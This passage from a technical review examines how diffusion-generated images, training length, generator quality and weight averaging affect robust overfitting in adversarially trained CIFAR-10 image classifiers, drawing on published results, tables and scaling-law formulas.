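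There is decent evidence that network size matters. With 1 million images, 400 epochs and the same batch size, Wang and colleagues got 65.5% from a WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters, compared with 63.4% from the WRN-28-10. When Gowal and colleagues added 5 million diffusion images on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 barely improved, from 42.6% to 42.8%, while the larger ResNet-152 went from 44.4% to 45.3%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports a similar pattern for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than their input does, which makes it possible to prove that they resist small perturbations. Adding generated data helped these networks less and less unless they also grew.

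Still, 64.5% was not the WRN-28-10's limit. It reached 67.3% when Wang and colleagues trained it for 2,400 epochs with larger batches and 20 million generated images. Huang and colleagues improved it without more images or epochs by adding a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of the diffusion model. With 1 million images and 400 epochs, this raised robust accuracy from 63.4% to 64.1%. The length of the runs therefore probably explains much of the plateau, and "insufficient capacity" is at best an incomplete explanation.

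A direct test of whether network capacity is the limit would train a small and a large network on the same range of pool sizes, for the same number of epochs. If capacity is the limit, the larger network's robustness should level off at a larger pool size. The published WRN-70-16 results cannot show this because the number of epochs rises with pool size, from 400 for 1 million images to 2,000 for 50 million.

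Bartoldson and colleagues also avoided leaving generated images undrawn. For their scaling laws, which are formulas that predict robustness from network size and the amount and quality of data, they generated enough images for each network to train on every image only once. This measures the benefit of each additional unique image. But a larger dataset also means longer training, so the design does not separate the benefit of more variety from that of more training.

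### One network, one dataset, one norm

Wang and colleagues ran most settings in the main experiment only once, because they lacked the resources to repeat them all. Their spread of 0.12 points comes from five runs of one setting, which used 1 million images.

That spread may understate the variation between runs with little or no generated data. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained ten WRN-28-10 networks without generated data, the spread was 0.39 points, about three times as large. Drops of 5 to 9 points are much larger than either spread. The exact size of the drop with 200,000 images is less certain, especially since it is 1.37 points under one attack and 0.80 under the other.

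Two experiments by Wang and colleagues also give different results for what looks like the same setting, and the discrepancy is unexplained. With 5 million images and batches of 512, accuracy under AutoAttack is 64.05% in the pool-size experiment but 65.2% in a separate comparison of batch sizes, apparently also after 400 epochs. The difference is about ten times the spread of the repeated runs, so some setting probably differed. It is also as large as most of the gain between 500,000 and 50 million images, so the small differences between the largest pools deserve little weight. The discrepancy does not affect the finding that the late fall disappears, which rests on comparisons within each run.

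Whether 500,000 images would be enough on another dataset is unknown. Wang and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-100, SVHN and TinyImageNet, and generated data improved robust accuracy there too. On SVHN, a WRN-28-10 reached 61.9% with 1 million generated images, compared with 56.8% in an earlier result without generated data. But they report only one accuracy per run and use early stopping by default, so their results don't show whether robustness fell after the selected checkpoint. The same is true of their CIFAR-10 networks trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations.

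The required number could well be different for datasets other than CIFAR-10. A pool of 500,000 images contains 50,000 per class for CIFAR-10 but only 5,000 per class for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 would therefore need 5 million images if the number per class matters, though 500,000 might be enough if only the total does. There seem to be no published best-to-last figures for CIFAR-100, SVHN or TinyImageNet with diffusion images that could settle this.

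No one appears to have repeated the pool-size experiment in 2025 or 2026 either. Huang and colleagues call the method arguably the most effective approach to robust overfitting so far, and they use it with pools of 1 million, 20 million and 50 million images, averaging their own results over three runs. But all three pools are larger than the one at which the fall in robustness had already stopped, and their results tables list one accuracy per setting without comparing the best and last checkpoints. They also take their baseline figures from earlier papers or released networks, so their work extends the original result but doesn't independently check it.

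## Does it matter which generator made the images?

The choice of generator matters a great deal. To keep robust accuracy from falling late in training, the images must be varied as well as realistic, and they must resemble photographs outside the training set as closely as they resemble those in it.

### Three generators, 1 million images each

Rebuffi and colleagues compared the diffusion model DDPM with two other generators, BigGAN and VDVAE. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into a code and rebuild them, and makes new images by decoding random codes.

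In one experiment, researchers sampled 5 million images from each generator and kept the 100,000 in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They then trained a WRN-28-10 on each set together with CIFAR-10, without weight averaging. Only the DDPM images kept robust test accuracy steady after the learning rate dropped.

The generators also differed in how much they raised the best robust accuracy. With weight averaging and early stopping, DDPM images added 6.3 points, BigGAN images 1.6, and VDVAE images 1.1.

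BigGAN's poor result is surprising because its selected images scored about as well as DDPM's (9.7 versus 9.4) on the Inception score, a common measure of image quality. The score is high when a standard classifier recognizes each image confidently and the images spread over many classes.

The experiment may exaggerate the contrast between generators, because Rebuffi and colleagues tuned the share of real images in each batch separately for each generator. If the BigGAN and VDVAE runs used a higher share than the DDPM run, some of their late decline could come from repeating the real images more often.

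### Complementarity and coverage

Generated images add little if they nearly duplicate the training images, and they can mislead the network if they look unlike any real photograph. Gowal and colleagues measured both problems with a nearest-neighbour test:

1. They took 10,000 generated images, 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the 10,000 test images.
2. They passed all 30,000 through Inception, a standard image classifier, and summarized its internal response to each image as 100 numbers.
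3. For each generated image, they found the closest of the other 29,999 and recorded which of the three groups it came from.

The shares of nearest neighbours in each group measure complementarity. For an ideal generator, each share would be one third, because its images would be equally close to unseen photographs, training photographs and each other.

Coverage measures variety. For each generated image, Gowal and colleagues also found the closest test image, then counted how many different test images were matched. Even CIFAR-10's own training images, which are real photographs, cover only 52% of the test images.

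The table also lists the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. A lower FID means the sets are closer. All figures except FID are percentages, and the last column is the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 at the best mix of real and generated images.

| Source of images | Nearest is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is a generated image | Test coverage | FID | Robust accuracy |
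|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.7 | 12.2 | 117.6 | 55.4 |
| VDVAE | 12.0 | 12.1 | 75.9 | 33.8 | 26.4 | 55.5 |
| BigGAN | 15.0 | 14.8 | 70.2 | 39.1 | 13.8 | 56.0 |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 48.3 | 2.57 | 58.2 |
| DDPM | 29.3 | 29.2 | 41.5 | 49.1 | 3.15 | 60.7 |

The blurry images from the Gaussian fit to each class are almost always closest to another image from the same generator. This is also true of 70% of BigGAN's images, so they are either far from real photographs or too similar to each other. DDPM is nearest to the ideal. Across the five generators, robust accuracy rises steadily as the share of images closest to another generated image falls.

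Mixup blends pairs of training images. About 90% of the resulting images are closest to a training image, and only 4% are closest to a test image. Mixup does little for robustness, and Gowal and colleagues suggest this may be because its images don't complement the training set.

Rebuffi and colleagues ran a similar test with a different measure of image similarity and included the real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. About 41% of the photographs were closest to another image from their own set, compared with 58% of DDPM's images and 78% of BigGAN's. By this measure, too, diffusion images are the closest substitute for real photographs, though an imperfect one, which is consistent with the photographs giving higher robust accuracy.

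### Why StyleGAN2 lost despite a better FID

StyleGAN2, another generative adversarial network, had a lower FID than DDPM, but its images gave 2.6 points less robust accuracy. To calculate FID, a program passes real and generated images through Inception and finds the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the network's responses to each set:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

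The subscripts stand for real and generated. Since the real images usually come from the training set, a generator that copied its training images would get a nearly perfect FID but add nothing new.

Gowal and colleagues suspect mild copying of this kind in StyleGAN2, because its images were closest to a training image slightly more often than to a test image. This evidence is weak, since the difference is about 90 images out of 10,000 and could easily be chance. StyleGAN2's images also covered slightly more of the training images (50.2%) than of the test images (48.3%), which also suggests copying. But such slight copying seems unlikely to lower robust accuracy by 2.6 points by itself.

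Images from StyleGAN2, which had a better FID than DDPM, raised clean accuracy by up to 3.5 points, compared with 2.1 for DDPM's images, but improved robustness less.

DDPM's FID is also in some doubt. Rebuffi and colleagues list 6.84 for their filtered DDPM images, while Gowal and colleagues describe an unfiltered set with an FID of 3.15, yet both report exactly 60.73% robust accuracy. If the filtered images produced that result, FID is an even worse predictor of which generator will help.

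### When imperfect images are enough

Gowal and colleagues also worked out conditions under which a network trained only on generated images would become as robust as one trained on unlimited real data. For a network of limited size, two conditions are enough:

- The classifier that labels the images must be right about every realistic image.
- The generator must produce every kind of image exactly as often as it occurs in reality.

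Training on generated images is then the same as training on real ones, so the result follows immediately. No actual generator meets the second condition.

With unlimited network size and computing power, two weaker conditions can replace the second one. First, the generator must have a nonzero chance of producing images like every realistic image. Second, it must never produce an image that is within the allowed perturbation of a realistic image but has a different label. Because no labels conflict, the network can then reach zero loss on everything the generator can produce, including all realistic images, so it is robust on those. Unrealistic images use up some of the network's capacity but do no other harm.

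This explains how even blurry images from the Gaussian fit could raise robust accuracy by 0.9 points. It also explains why better generators help more in practice, since a real network has limited capacity and fitting unrealistic images leaves less of it for realistic ones.

An experiment by Gowal and colleagues supports the idea that larger networks cope better with poor images. They treated BigGAN's images as the "real" data and trained networks on a set that was 99% Gaussian images and 1% BigGAN images. They increased the number of classes in that 1% from none to ten. Robust accuracy on new BigGAN images improved much more for large networks than for small ones. With all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 beat a ResNet-18 by 17.4 points.

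The conditions assume an endless supply of images, so they describe how robust a network could become but do not predict whether its robustness will fall when it trains repeatedly on a limited pool.

### Overfitting to the generator

A network can also learn features of the generator's images that do not carry over to photographs. If a network is trained only on generated images, this problem shows up as worse performance on CIFAR-10 than on new generated images. Gowal and colleagues found that this gap was nine times as large with BigGAN as with DDPM.

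| Generator | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Gap to fresh generated images |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 58.4% | 5.7 points |
| BigGAN | 43.3% | 51.6 points |

The BigGAN network must therefore have classified about 95% of fresh BigGAN images correctly under attack. Since it had never seen those images, it had learned to recognize BigGAN's version of each class and was not relying on memory of individual pictures. Fewer than half of real photographs matched that version well enough for the network to classify them correctly under attack.

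Low variety probably makes BigGAN's images easy to classify, as Gowal and colleagues suggest. Filtering may have made them easier still, since the BigGAN training set contained only the top-scoring fifth of the images, while the DDPM set was unfiltered.

These gaps also give a minimum distance between generated and real images. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, use this inequality for a classifier $f$:

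$$|R_{\text{real}}(f) - R_{\text{gen}}(f)| \le d_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

Here $R$ is the classifier's error rate on each kind of image. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same set of labelled images. It ranges from 0, when the sources' distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

The inequality also holds for errors under attack, so the gaps above imply that the distance from CIFAR-10 is at least 0.52 for BigGAN and at least 0.06 for DDPM. DDPM's true distance could be much larger, because a single classifier does not pick up every difference.

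Overfitting to the generator is a different problem from robust overfitting, but it may help explain the late decline with BigGAN images. If a network soon classifies nearly all the BigGAN images correctly, most of the remaining loss comes from the 50,000 real images. The network could then memorize the real images much as it would without generated data. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly.

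### Image quality within one diffusion model

FID is a better guide to robust accuracy when the images come from a single generator. Wang and colleagues varied the number of noise-removal steps in their diffusion model, EDM, and trained a WRN-28-10 on 1 million images from each setting. They tested both a class-conditional model and an unconditional one, whose images they labeled with a classifier. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

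| Steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24% | 2.00 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 25 | 1.84 | 63.31% | 1.98 | 62.40% |
| 30 | 1.86 | 63.25% | 1.99 | 62.33% |
| 35 | 1.87 | 63.13% | 2.00 | 62.37% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

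Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from avoiding very bad images. With the class-conditional model, going from 5 sampling steps to 10 adds 5.0 points, and going from 10 to 20 adds only 0.5. The differences between 15 and 40 steps are close to the variation between repeated runs. These small differences are probably not all noise, though, because ranking the class-conditional settings by FID gives almost the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy.

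Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only the procedure an older diffusion model used to remove noise. As FID improved from 10.1 to 4.0 and then 3.0, robust accuracy rose from 60.5% to 61.3% and then 61.5%, with almost no change in generation time.

FID does not fully predict robust accuracy. The 10-step class-conditional images have a worse FID than the best unconditional images (2.48 against 1.96) but give slightly higher robust accuracy, probably because their labels are more accurate.

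FID is an even less reliable guide when comparing different kinds of generator. The 5-step diffusion images have a worse FID than BigGAN's (35.5 against 13.8) but gave higher robust accuracy (57.8% against 56.0%). The two results come from different training set-ups, but both set-ups reach 54.4% without generated data, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

These experiments report one accuracy per setting and do not compare the best and last checkpoints. They show that better images raise robust accuracy, but not how good the images must be to keep it from falling late in training. The evidence on that comes mainly from the three training curves of Rebuffi and colleagues.

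### How image quality limits the value of more images

Adding more images also stops helping sooner when the images are poor. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this using seven sets of generated CIFAR-10 images, with FIDs from 35.5 down to 1.65. Five sets came from EDM, run with different numbers of steps, and two came from the newer generators PFGM++ and Discriminator Guidance. They trained networks of eight sizes on 5 million to 100 million of these images. They used no real photographs and trained on each image about once.

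They tried three formulas for predicting the loss on test images under attack. The second was a simple formula that fitted poorly when they included the worst images, so they designed a third in which image quality limits the benefit of quantity. With the symbols changed to avoid clashes with earlier ones, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{W^{a}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q F)^{k/b}\right)^{b} + E + c\,\ln(1+F)$$

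where $W$ is the number of weights in the network, $D$ the number of images and $F$ their FID. The first term shrinks as the network grows. The last two give the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become, and this is higher for worse images.

The middle term contains the limit. Adding images shrinks $B/D$ towards zero but does nothing to $(QF)^{k/b}$, which depends only on quality. Once the quality part is the larger of the two, extra images make little difference. The two parts are equal when

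$$D = \frac{B}{(QF)^{k/b}}$$

The fitted constants are $B = 7000$, $Q = 0.007$, $k = 0.6$ and $b = 0.22$, so the exponent $k/b$ is about 2.73. For the worst images, with an FID of 35.54:

$$(0.007 \times 35.54)^{2.73} \approx 0.0225 \qquad D \approx \frac{7000}{0.0225} \approx 310{,}000$$

For 20-step EDM images, which have an FID of 1.82, the quality part is about 0.0000068 and $D$ is about 1 billion. An FID about 20 times lower therefore raises the crossover point by a factor of more than 3,000.

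The next table gives the value of the whole middle term, calculated from the same constants. Lower values mean less loss.

| Number of images | FID 35.54 | FID 1.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.461 | 0.336 |
| 10 million | 0.437 | 0.203 |
| 100 million | 0.434 | 0.124 |
| 1 billion | 0.434 | 0.085 |
| Unlimited | 0.434 | 0.073 |

Going from 1 million to 100 million images cuts this part of the loss by 63% with the good images and by only 6% with the poor ones.

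Image quality also affects how best to use extra computing power. According to the first of the three formulas, someone with ten times as much computing power should use about 2.7 times as many images if they come from PFGM++, but only 1.9 times as many if they come from 5-step EDM. With poor images, more of the extra power should go into a larger network.

The crossover points are rough estimates. Both lie outside the range of the experiments, which used datasets of 5 million to 300 million images, with only one network trained on the largest. Bartoldson and colleagues also left out networks with fewer than 100 million weights trained on more than 10 million good images, because these did worse than the formula predicted. A WRN-28-10, which has 36 million weights, falls in that group when trained on 20 million or 50 million images.

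Bartoldson and colleagues call the early levelling-off with poor images "overfitting", but it is not robust overfitting. Under the formula, adding images can only lower the loss or leave it almost unchanged, so robustness can plateau but not fall. The experiments also provide little evidence about what happens when training repeats a limited pool, because the networks saw most images only once.

### Newer generators

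A better generator would probably help little on CIFAR-10. With 100 million images, moving from 20-step EDM images (FID 1.82) to Discriminator Guidance images (FID 1.65) would lower the predicted loss by about 0.003. This corresponds to a gain of about 0.2 points of robust accuracy under the conversion that Bartoldson and colleagues use.

For their CIFAR-10 experiments in 2026, Huang and colleagues still used the EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. For ImageNet, they generated 4 million images with LightningDiT, a newer diffusion model. They did not compare LightningDiT with other generators, so its effect on robust overfitting is unknown.

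Kua and Song made a broader comparison in November 2026, but with ordinary rather than adversarial training. They tested a variational autoencoder, two kinds of diffusion model and flow matching, a newer method that learns to turn noise into images along simple paths. For each dataset, all four generators trained only on the classifier's training set and processed the same number of images.

On five of the six datasets, generators whose images were detectably further from the real data tended to improve accuracy less. But ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and flipping real images, achieved most of the largest gains. In adversarial training, ordinary augmentation is a weaker substitute for generated images. At the same network size, Rebuffi and colleagues got 57.5% robust accuracy with CutMix, their best conventional augmentation, and 60.7% with diffusion images.

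## Can training run long without early stopping?

With enough generated data, a CIFAR-10 classifier can train for thousands of epochs and finish about as robust as it was at any earlier point in training. Wang and colleagues showed this for runs of up to 2,400 epochs. Others have since set new records with runs of about 10,000 epochs, but they did not publish the comparison of checkpoints that would rule out a small late decline.

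In these papers, training runs to the end and early stopping only means choosing which checkpoint to test, so the question is whether that choice still affects the results.

### Runs of 400 to 2,400 epochs

Wang and colleagues trained eight WRN-28-10 networks with batches of 2,048 images. Two used only CIFAR-10, and the other six also used a pool of 20 million generated images at a ratio of 0.2. Each network had its own learning-rate schedule, so the 400-epoch network is not an early checkpoint of the 2,400-epoch one.

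The table gives test accuracy in percent, first at the checkpoint that did best on held-out images and then at the last checkpoint. As before, a negative drop means the last checkpoint did better.

| Generated images | Epochs | Best epoch | Clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 400 | 86 | 84.41 → 82.18 | 55.23 → 46.21 | 54.57 → 44.89 | 9.68 |
| none | 800 | 88 | 83.60 → 82.15 | 53.86 → 45.75 | 53.13 → 44.58 | 8.55 |
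| 20M | 400 | 370 | 91.27 → 91.45 | 64.65 → 64.80 | 63.69 → 63.84 | −0.15 |
| 20M | 800 | 755 | 92.08 → 92.14 | 66.61 → 66.72 | 65.66 → 65.63 | 0.03 |
| 20M | 1,200 | 1,154 | 92.43 → 92.32 | 67.45 → 67.64 | 66.31 → 66.60 | −0.29 |
| 20M | 1,600 | 1,593 | 92.51 → 92.61 | 68.05 → 67.98 | 67.14 → 67.10 | 0.04 |
| 20M | 2,000 | 1,978 | 92.41 → 92.55 | 68.32 → 68.30 | 67.22 → 67.17 | 0.05 |
| 20M | 2,400 | 2,358 | 92.58 → 92.54 | 68.43 → 68.39 | 67.31 → 67.30 | 0.01 |

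With generated data, the best and last checkpoints never differ by more than 0.29 points under AutoAttack, and in that run the last one was better. Averaged over the six runs, the last checkpoint is 0.05 points ahead. (The paper prints the 800-epoch difference as a gain of 0.03, but its own accuracies show a loss of 0.03.)

Without generated data, doubling the training length made both the best and last checkpoints worse. The best lost 1.4 points and the last lost 0.3, so the drop between them was slightly smaller in the longer run.

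Wang and colleagues say that short runs with generated data show "robust underfitting", because the last checkpoint beats the selected one. But the differences are tiny, and in one case the selected checkpoint is better. The higher final accuracy of longer runs is better evidence of underfitting.

### How much each added epoch gains

Robust accuracy at the last checkpoint rose by 3.5 points between 400 and 2,400 epochs, and more than half of that gain came from the first 400 added epochs.

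| Training length | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain per 100 added epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 400 → 800 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
| 800 → 1,200 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 1,200 → 1,600 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1,600 → 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 → 2,400 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The last two gains are about the size of the variation between repeated runs (0.12 points). But PGD-40 accuracy rose by 0.4 points over the same 800 epochs, so the network was probably still improving a little. Those 800 epochs took about 46 hours on four A100 GPUs, a third of the 138 hours for the whole run.

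Longer runs also use more of the images in the pool, which could explain some of the gain. By the earlier formula for draws with replacement, the 400-epoch run used about 11 million different generated images and the 2,400-epoch run used nearly all 20 million. In the 400-epoch experiments on pool size, each doubling of the number of different images used added about 0.4 points. Going from 11 to 20 million should add only about 0.3 points, so most of the 3.5 points must come from the longer training.

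Longer training makes a large pool more useful. At 400 epochs, a pool of 20 million images gave only 0.2 points more than a pool of 5 million. At 1,600 epochs, the difference was 0.8 points (67.1% against 66.3%), though going from 20 million to 50 million still made almost no difference.

Small pools also gain less from longer training. When selected checkpoints are compared, doubling the length from 400 to 800 epochs added 0.6 points with 1 million images, 1.3 with 5 million and 2.0 with 20 million. The batch size also doubled in the runs with the two smaller pools, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

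### Is the learning-rate schedule responsible?

The learning rate schedule could also explain the flat curves. In the original experiments on robust overfitting, test robustness peaked just after a sudden tenfold cut in the learning rate. Wang and colleagues instead used a smooth cosine schedule. Gowal and colleagues also used one, and wrote that it makes early stopping unnecessary. If that were true in general, the benefit attributed to the generated images might come from the schedule.

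Gowal and colleagues may well have been right that their own runs with generated data did not need early stopping, but the cosine schedule was not the reason. The two runs without generated data used the same schedule and still lost 9.7 and 8.6 points. Rice and colleagues had also tried a cosine schedule, over 200 epochs, and robustness still peaked well before the end. Rebuffi and colleagues cut the learning rate suddenly instead, and robustness held steady once they added diffusion images.

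The timing of the peak is also hard to explain by the learning rate. On a plain cosine schedule, the rate at epoch 88 of 800 is still 97% of its starting value, so it had barely dropped when the decline from that peak began.

The peak seems to depend on how often the network has seen the real images. It came at epoch 86 in the 400-epoch run and at epoch 88 in the 800-epoch run. In the pool-size experiment, which used smaller batches of 512, it came at epoch 91, even though that network had made about 8,900 weight updates by then, compared with about 2,100 for the other two. These are only three runs, and the held-out set is too small to locate a peak exactly. With generated data at a ratio of 0.2, the network reaches 90 views of each real image at epoch 450, but the 2,400-epoch run continued to 480 views without a decline.

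A learning-rate schedule can still hide robust overfitting, as in the 50-epoch run described earlier. Rice and colleagues also tried a 200-epoch cyclic schedule, in which the learning rate rises and then falls, and the best checkpoint again came near the end. But when they extended the schedule to 300 epochs, both the best and the last checkpoints got worse.

Lengthening the schedule is therefore a more demanding test than comparing two checkpoints of one run. Longer training reduces robustness under both the cyclic and the cosine schedule when the model trains on CIFAR-10 alone. Wang and colleagues found no measurable loss at any length they tried when training with 20 million generated images.

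### Why researchers kept early stopping

Wang and colleagues concluded that early stopping is "less important" with generated data, but they still used it for their main results. To choose the checkpoint, they attacked their 1,024 held-out images with PGD-40 after every epoch. They kept early stopping to be consistent with earlier work, and because it clearly helps without generated data and does no harm when data is plentiful. Gowal and colleagues also kept it, but only for consistency.

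A fair baseline requires choosing the checkpoint the same way for the networks trained with and without generated images. At 400 epochs, the 20 million generated images raise robust accuracy by 9.1 points if both networks use their selected checkpoint, but by 19.0 points if both use their last.

Early stopping also helps when the pool of generated images turns out to be too small. With 100,000 generated images, the last checkpoint was 5.4 points worse than the one early stopping would have kept. Someone working with a new dataset does not know in advance how many images are enough, but a held-out set would show the decline if there were too few.

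The costs are modest:

- The network loses about 2% of the real training images.
- The attacks take extra computing time. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that adversarial training costs as much as 27 forward passes per image (a forward pass is one run of the network on an image). By the same accounting, a 40-step attack costs about 80, so attacking 1,024 images after every epoch adds roughly 6%.
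- The selection can pick a slightly worse checkpoint than the last one, as it did in two of the six runs with generated data.

The third drawback is that 1,024 images are too few to rank similar checkpoints. A robust accuracy of 65% measured on that many images has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Some of this error cancels when checkpoints are compared on the same images, but the set still can't detect differences of 0.1 points. It works well for detecting a drop of several points but poorly for choosing among the last fifty epochs.

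In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) dropped early stopping, mainly to simplify the procedure. They trained on all 50,000 real images and tested the last checkpoint. They also trained a WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs with nearly the same settings as Wang and colleagues but a different optimizer. It reached 67.4%, compared with 67.3% in the original. This is the closest thing to an independent repeat of the longest run in the table, and it suggests that the final accuracy does not depend on picking a checkpoint.

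### The longest runs

The two best published results on CIFAR-10 both come from runs of about 10,000 epochs.

| Source | Network | Epochs | Robust accuracy | Checkpoint tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 67.3% | best and last |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 70.7% | selected on held-out images |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 72.5% | last |
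| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | about 10,000 | 73.7% | not stated |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 75.0% | last |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 366-million-parameter network for 10,000 epochs and report a single robust accuracy, 73.71%, without comparing the best and last checkpoints. A run this long can therefore produce a very robust network, either at the end or earlier, but with only one reported figure we can't tell whether robustness declined at some point during training.

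A network trained only on 300 million generated images, each used once, reached 71.7%. The run was equivalent to 6,000 epochs but repeated no images, so it provides little evidence about whether a network can safely reuse the same data for that long.

Wu and colleagues' results are more informative on this point because they come from the last checkpoint. They trained vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into small patches and learn how the patches relate, on real images and 50 million generated ones, mixed in a ratio of two to eight. Extending the smaller network's training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs raised its robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5%. The larger network's robust accuracy rose from 72.2% at 2,000 epochs to 75.0% at 10,000, by which time it had trained on each real image 2,000 times.

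A record result at the last checkpoint makes a large late decline unlikely, although a small one remains possible. The architecture may also matter. When Wu and colleagues trained the smaller transformer on CIFAR-10 alone for 1,000 epochs, it finished at 56.9% under PGD-40, compared with 45.8% for the WRN-28-10 after 800 epochs. The transformer may therefore be less prone to robust overfitting, perhaps because of its much stronger penalty on large weights. Without a training curve, there is no way to tell how far its accuracy had fallen from its peak.

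Wu and colleagues report a 3.9-point improvement over an earlier record of 71.07%, but their result is 1.3 points above the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues achieved.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, does not seem to include the newer result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the WRN-94-16 in first place for CIFAR-10, and *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list, none from after 2024. Wu and colleagues' 75.0% appears to be the highest published figure as of late 2026, but the leaderboard is no longer a reliable way to check.

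Longer training alone is unlikely to take these numbers much further. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power and perfect images. They estimate that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, whereas their record run took a little over $10^{21}$. Part of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Three members of their group classified the attacked images that had fooled the record network, and their answers implied an average human accuracy of about 90% on the full test set. Some attacks within the usual bound had changed the image so much that it no longer showed the labelled object.

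### Certified networks also gain from longer training

Generated data can make longer training worthwhile even when robust overfitting does not occur. The evidence comes from certified networks, for which a proof guarantees that no perturbation within the bound can change the answer on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with that guarantee.

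Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, trained four kinds of certified network on CIFAR-10, with and without the images Wang and colleagues generated, and varied the number of epochs. The table shows certified accuracy in percent for the shortest and longest runs. The first three rows use the usual $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255, and the last two use an $\ell_2$ bound of 36/255.

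| Network | Epochs | No generated data | 5M generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$-dist Net | 800 → 1,600 | 34.25 → 34.00 | 36.00 → 37.20 |
| SortNet with dropout | 3,000 → 6,000 | 39.72 → 39.05 | 40.35 → 40.23 |
| SortNet without dropout | 3,000 → 6,000 | 37.44 → 36.50 | 41.71 → 41.52 |
| LOT-L | 200 → 600 | 64.53 → 64.39 | 67.47 → 69.05 |
| GloroNet-L | 800 → 2,400 | 65.09 → 65.21 | 66.80 → 68.12 |

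Without generated data, longer training made almost no difference or did slight harm. With generated data, three of the five networks gained between 1.2 and 1.6 points. Neither version of SortNet benefited, but its losses were smaller than without the extra images. Altstidl and colleagues warn that small changes, including a different random seed, can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, so only the larger differences in the table are meaningful.

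Generated data also changed which settings worked best. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to limit memorization. It helped SortNet when the network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but SortNet did better without it with 5 million generated images. Other ways to limit memorization may also become less useful once a network has enough data.

In all these certified networks, the best and last checkpoints differed by less than half a point even without generated data, so the extra images could not have helped by preventing a late drop in accuracy. In ordinary adversarial training, preventing that drop makes long runs safe, but some of the accuracy they gain could likewise come from the network having more to learn.

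## What does weight averaging add?

Weight averaging usually raises robust accuracy by a point or more, but it does not stop robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues used it in every run, with and without generated data, so averaging alone cannot explain why robustness fell in some runs and held steady in others. An earlier experiment by Rebuffi and colleagues suggests that generated images don't need averaging to prevent this decline, because diffusion images kept robustness steady even with averaging switched off.

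### How far back the average reaches

With weight averaging, the training program keeps two sets of weights. It trains the first set, $\theta$, as usual. After every step, it moves the second set, $\theta'$, slightly towards the first:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

$\theta'$ is an exponential moving average of $\theta$ with decay rate $\tau$. Testing uses only $\theta'$. The average does not affect training, because the updates to $\theta$ never depend on $\theta'$.

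Applying the rule repeatedly shows how much the network from $k$ steps ago contributes to the average:

$$(1-\tau)\,\tau^{k}$$

With a decay rate of $\tau = 0.995$, about 63% of the average comes from the last 200 steps and more than 99% from the last 1,000. A convenient measure of how far back the average reaches is $1/(1-\tau)$ steps, which is 200 for $\tau = 0.995$ and 1,000 for $\tau = 0.999$. The number of epochs this covers depends on the batch size.

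| Decay rate | Memory in steps | Epochs, batch of 128 | Batch of 512 | Batch of 1,024 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9925 | 133 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.6 | 10.2 | 20.5 | 41.0 |

Wang and colleagues used a decay rate of 0.995 throughout, so their average covered about 2 epochs in the pool-size experiment and about 8 in the runs of up to 2,400 epochs.

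### Why averaging alone does not stop the fall

The average discounts old weights too quickly to preserve an early peak. In the 400-epoch run without generated data, robustness peaked at epoch 91, and training continued for about 30,000 more steps. By the end, all the networks up to the peak made up only $0.995^{30{,}000}$, or about $10^{-65}$, of the average. With a decay rate of 0.999, their share would still be only about $10^{-13}$. The final average still lost 9 points because it consisted almost entirely of networks that had already overfitted.

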